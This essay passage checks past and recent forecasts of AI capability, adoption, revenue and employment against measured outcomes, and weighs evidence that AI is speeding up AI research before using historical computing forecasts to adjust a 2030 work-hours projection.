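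In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, but this explanation does not cover the AI questions.

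The LEAP panel has made the same mistake since. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best system to score 14 per cent in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, the set had only 15 problems, so five correct answers were enough. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before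 the survey ended.

The panel may also have been too cautious about the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about a 6 per cent chance a year. In October 2026, OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which Kagan-Kans reported on, settled half of one problem.

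### Epoch AI's comparison for 2025

Not every group was too cautious. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 replied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median answers with what happened.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
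| Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close except for the one on hacking, where scores were 20 points higher than forecast. Only the software forecast was too high, and flaws in the test may explain part of that miss. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI later audited the test and found that many of its checks rejected correct solutions.

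These forecasters probably did better than those of 2022 because they were looking only one year ahead and because they were enthusiasts. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They may also have had a better starting point, because shortly before the end of 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the mathematics score from 2 to 24 per cent.

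Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Starting from that figure, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted about $19 billion, still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

### Revenue is a poor substitute for adoption

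Of the measures in Epoch AI's comparison, revenue comes closest to showing how far AI has spread, but it measures money rather than users. According to Allen, the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's old survey question, grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. AI companies' revenue grew by about 375 per cent over the calendar year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the companies sell worldwide and to individuals, but existing customers must have been spending much more. A forecaster could have predicted exactly how many firms would adopt AI and still have missed the revenue badly.

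Firms' plans provide the best test of adoption forecasts. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the answers with what firms reported six months later. Adoption was at first slower than expected, then briefly faster, and then about as expected. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, where both economists work, puts the average error within 2 percentage points, although accuracy varied greatly between industries.

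A 2-point error matters more when 4 per cent of firms use AI than when 20 per cent do. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. The share started at 3.7 per cent, so the firms' forecast was at least 4.6 per cent and the result was 4.2. Assuming no change would have been about as accurate. TechInformed also reports that in late 2025 firms expected the share to reach a little over 20 per cent, and it reached just over 21. Assuming no change would have missed by about 3 points, so by then firms' plans were the better forecast.

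Since then firms have again underestimated their use of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By early October, 24.6 per cent were using it.

LEAP's forecast for work hours is harder to score because the organisers gave the panel the wrong starting point. They told panellists that generative AI assisted 2 per cent of work hours, based on an early version of a paper by Bick and his colleagues. A later version implied 4.1 per cent for November 2024. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page, quotes the panel's medians as 4 per cent for 2025, 8 per cent for 2027 and 18 per cent for 2030. According to AI CERTs, a training company that summarised the survey, the share was already 5.7 per cent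 in August 2025. The panel's forecast for 2025 was therefore too low, but the panel overestimated growth. It expected the share to double from the figure it was given, and the share grew by about 40 per cent.

The panel expected a ninefold rise by 2030. From the corrected starting point, that would be 37 per cent of work hours instead of 18. Nobody knows which figure the panellists would have chosen. If the share keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it has since 2024, it will be about 12 per cent in 2030, or between 17 and 20 per cent if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The panel's forecast of 18 per cent therefore depends on growth continuing to compound for four more years.

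In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Musk was promoting his own company, so his forecast is weak evidence about how accurate experts are in general.

### Jobs and output

Forecasts about jobs and output are the furthest from being checked. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent said it had made no difference, 2.3 per cent that it had raised employment and 2.0 per cent that it had lowered it. Two years earlier, 94.6 per cent had reported no change. These figures are only partly reassuring, because a firm that loses work to a rival with better AI would probably attribute the loss to the rival rather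 than to AI.

Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on jobs or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives who used AI averaged about an hour and a half a week. The executives expected a noticeable effect over the next three years, while employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. Since the executives had seen almost no effect so far, they were unlikely to be extrapolating from a trend.

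The evidence on whether AI has reduced young people's employment is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was largely unrelated to whether the employer had adopted AI.

Amodei's forecast runs until about 2030. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026 (HRD America, December 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*), so it would have to more than double in under four years to reach the bottom of his range. The first of LEAP's longer diffusion forecasts to come due is the 8 per cent of work hours for 2027. A straight line through the figures since 2024 gives between 7.5 and 8 per cent for the middle of that year, so a result near 8 would not show whether the panel knew anything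 beyond the trend.

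## Do the old errors tell us anything about forecasts for AI?

Most forecasts of AI's spread are for 2030 or later, so for now the record of computer forecasts is one of the few outside checks on them. Computer experts predicted widespread use too early, misjudged who would own the machines, missed important uses and expected job losses too soon, but they extrapolated costs well. These patterns probably apply to the use of AI inside organisations, but they are a poor guide to how fast AI itself improves.

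### Will widespread use come late again?

Online services reached homes ten to sixteen years later than forecast, partly because every household first had to buy a terminal or a computer. People used ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned, and within four years of its release more than a billion people were using AI. The internet took about fourteen years from the opening of the World Wide Web to reach a billion users. A forecaster who assumed the old delays would apply to public access to AI would already have been badly wrong.

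AI use at work looks more like computer use in the 1970s. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55 per cent of workers did not use AI for their jobs even once a month. Nine per cent said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and they accounted for over half of the hours saved. Enthusiasts may exaggerate how much time they save, which would make the savings look more concentrated than they are.

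Software development can show whether faster workers turn out more finished products, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves dated records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three.

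| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for others to review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues say the gains shrink because people still have to review changes and launch products. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For example, if output depended equally on code, *c*, and human checking, *h*, that elasticity would make output the cube root of 2/(1/*c*³ + 1/*h*³). Doubling the code without more checking would then raise output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

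Customers can be a bottleneck too. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces in the study. Either the extra apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so it could miss a good deal of useful work.

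Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found a similar bottleneck in research. They surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The scientists put most of that time back into research, but nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, quotes Mihai Codreanu as saying that tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at" still hold discovery back. The survey came largely from Google, which sells AI, so its evidence of a bottleneck is probably more trustworthy than its estimate of the time saved. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also ranks checking AI-generated ideas first among the problems facing people who fund science.

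But AI may be able to do some of the work that delayed earlier machines. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, and doctors ignored MYCIN partly because someone had to type in the patient's details. A current AI system can read the notes itself, convert old records and write instructions for staff. Successive coding tools have also helped with more of the steps between writing code and releasing software. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30 per cent, which is progress but still small compared with a seventeenfold increase in code.

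Delays in the use of AI at work therefore seem likely, but they could be much shorter than the delays with early computers if AI becomes good at checking work as well as producing it.

### A trend that may be getting steeper

Extrapolating from trends was the most reliable forecasting method of the computer era. Moore's forecast for chips was slightly too high because the doublings slowed. Recent AI forecasts based on trends have usually been too low.

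Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a clear example. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. In January 2026 the best model could do about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours. The trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for faster recent growth. By early March a new model had measured about 12 hours. That estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already thought the forecast much too cautious.

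One possible reason is that AI now helps to build AI. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff examined the company's internal data over eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

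*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than most office work.

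Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for total AI progress to double. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half of it and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

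Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement requires labour to speed up four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The calculation is very uncertain, but it implies that ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, which is a bottleneck even at the company that probably uses AI most deeply.

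Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) In 1965 Harrington also treated a few years of fast growth as the start of a lasting acceleration, but he was measuring a recovery from recession. METR's case is better because METR ruled out the most obvious alternative cause, but it still rests on one year at one company.

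Faster research would not shorten every delay in adoption. A hospital that takes two years to approve a system would still take two years, and the system might be obsolete by then.

### Who will own it, and what will they use it for?

AI now comes mainly from a few companies' data centres, and the history of computing supports both a forecast that it will stay there and one that it will move onto machines people own. Experts of the 1960s expected a few central machines to supply everyone's computing, but for decades most people used their own computers instead. AI could make the same move, since companies already publish models that run on an ordinary laptop. But the users Licklider and Taylor described had a strong reason to leave the central computer, because the line to it would soon cost more than the processing. Today the line costs almost nothing, and the largest models need far more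 memory than a home computer has. Cloud computing has also brought back much of the old central arrangement.

Forecasters will probably miss uses again, since nobody can list a use before someone thinks of it. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panel about AI companionship, a use that IBM's panel of 1970 would hardly have considered. The median expert expected AI to provide daily companionship to 15 per cent of adults by 2030, but people were already using chatbots as companions when the panel answered.

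Researchers should at least notice new uses sooner. IBM's panel relied only on its members' ideas, while Codreanu and colleagues analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Studies like these sort messages into categories, though, so researchers could miss a new use if it is put in an existing category.

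### Job losses so far

In 1964, RAND's panel expected automation to displace a quarter of the workforce in about eleven years. AI has not displaced workers on that scale so far. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten had seen no effect from AI on jobs at their firms in three years.

Executives may not count people they would otherwise have hired, though. Clerical work stopped growing around 1980, and computers probably held it down by reducing hiring.

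Those executives did expect AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. The same cut across the roughly 159 million American payroll jobs would remove about 1.1 million, which would be noticeable but far short of RAND's forecast.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a much wider range for 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In its extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The difference comes mostly from the paper's starting assumptions about how AI's abilities will develop, and the old forecasts provide little evidence about those.

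People who build AI expect much more of it than other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, against 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment. The production engineers of 1971 were too optimistic about their own factories. But programming is one of the things AI does best, so Anthropic's staff could be right about their own jobs but a poor guide to other people's.

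The optimists of the 1960s were right about employment because machines took over some tasks and people moved to others. That reason for optimism weakens as AI becomes able to do more of the other tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts when artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as people in every area, would exist. The median expert gave it an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. On that timetable, the cases in the old record look much like the years to 2030 but not like the 2050s.

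### What writers make of the 1960s

Several writers have used the automation debate of the 1960s to argue about the present. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that the fears in the Triple Revolution memorandum might have been premature, since wages had stagnated from the 1970s and workers' share of national income had fallen. American payrolls have grown by about 17 million jobs since the book came out, so those fears still look premature.

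The economist David Autor took a calmer view the same year in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*. He argued that commentators overestimate how much machines replace workers and overlook that machines also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. He also warned that the past could not settle the question for AI. This is a fair use of the history because it explains why earlier alarms were wrong without assuming that the explanation still holds.

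Sceptics in 2026 often add that technologies take a long time to invent and to adopt, and that the signers of 1964 assumed rapid progress. Their opponents can reply that the signers relied on three years of productivity statistics, whereas anyone can now give an AI system a task and check the result. That is a good reply about what machines can do, but it does not address how long people take to adopt them.

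Solow's remark about computers has also been applied to AI. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* adapts it as a subtitle, "You can see AI everywhere except in the productivity statistics". Blekhman was responding to two papers in *Nature* on AI systems that did in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months. One of the systems identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, but doctors will still need years of trials to learn whether it works. However, American productivity growth did pick up about eight years after Solow's original remark.

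### Stretching a current forecast

In 2025, the median expert on LEAP's panel forecast that generative AI would assist 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030. Multiplying the five years from 2025 to 2030 by a stretch ratio from an earlier forecast, then adding the result to 2025, gives a date adjusted for past errors.

The table includes one forecast from outside computing, for 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The country passed that number in 1987. If the forecast dates from 1980, reaching that number took seven years instead of the predicted twenty, a ratio of 0.35.

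| Earlier forecast | Stretch ratio | Adjusted date for 18% of work hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, about 1980 | 0.35 | 2027 |
| Greenberger, 1964: online service as common as the telephone | 1.4 | 2032 |
| Baran, 1970: home market starts | 2.0 | 2035 |
| RAND, 1964: median of the eight events that have happened | 2.2 | 2036 |
| RAND, 1964: upper estimate for all eleven events | 2.6 | 2038 |
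| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: networks of critical size | 3.7 | About 2044 |

The computing forecasts imply a date between 2032 and 2044. Recent growth suggests a date early in that range or before it. A straight line through the figures since 2024 would reach 18 per cent in about 2034, a ratio of 1.8, and compound growth at the recent rate would reach it in about 2030. For the mobile phone ratio to hold, the share would have to almost triple in about a year.

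This adjustment is much weaker evidence than the table suggests. Greenberger, Baran and RAND's panel were all forecasting the same technology in the same decade, and most of their errors had related causes. Twenty forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as two independent ones (20/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). The adjustment also depends heavily on which technology we pick, since the mobile phone moves the date forward and the computer moves it back.

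LEAP's panellists may also have allowed for slow adoption already. Economists and computer scientists know how slowly electric motors spread, and if the panel had expected widespread AI use to arrive as fast as RAND's experts expected office automation to, it would presumably have chosen a higher number than 18. If the panellists did allow for slow adoption, stretching their date would correct for it twice. They also started from a figure that was too low, and the ratio can't correct that.

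Traders in a prediction market on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, put the chance that the share would exceed 20 per cent at slightly better than even. Only a handful of people seem to have traded, so this is weak evidence too, but it points in the opposite direction from the old ratios. The dates in the 2030s are reasonable as the slow end of a planner's range, but they don't justify moving the middle of the range by six years.
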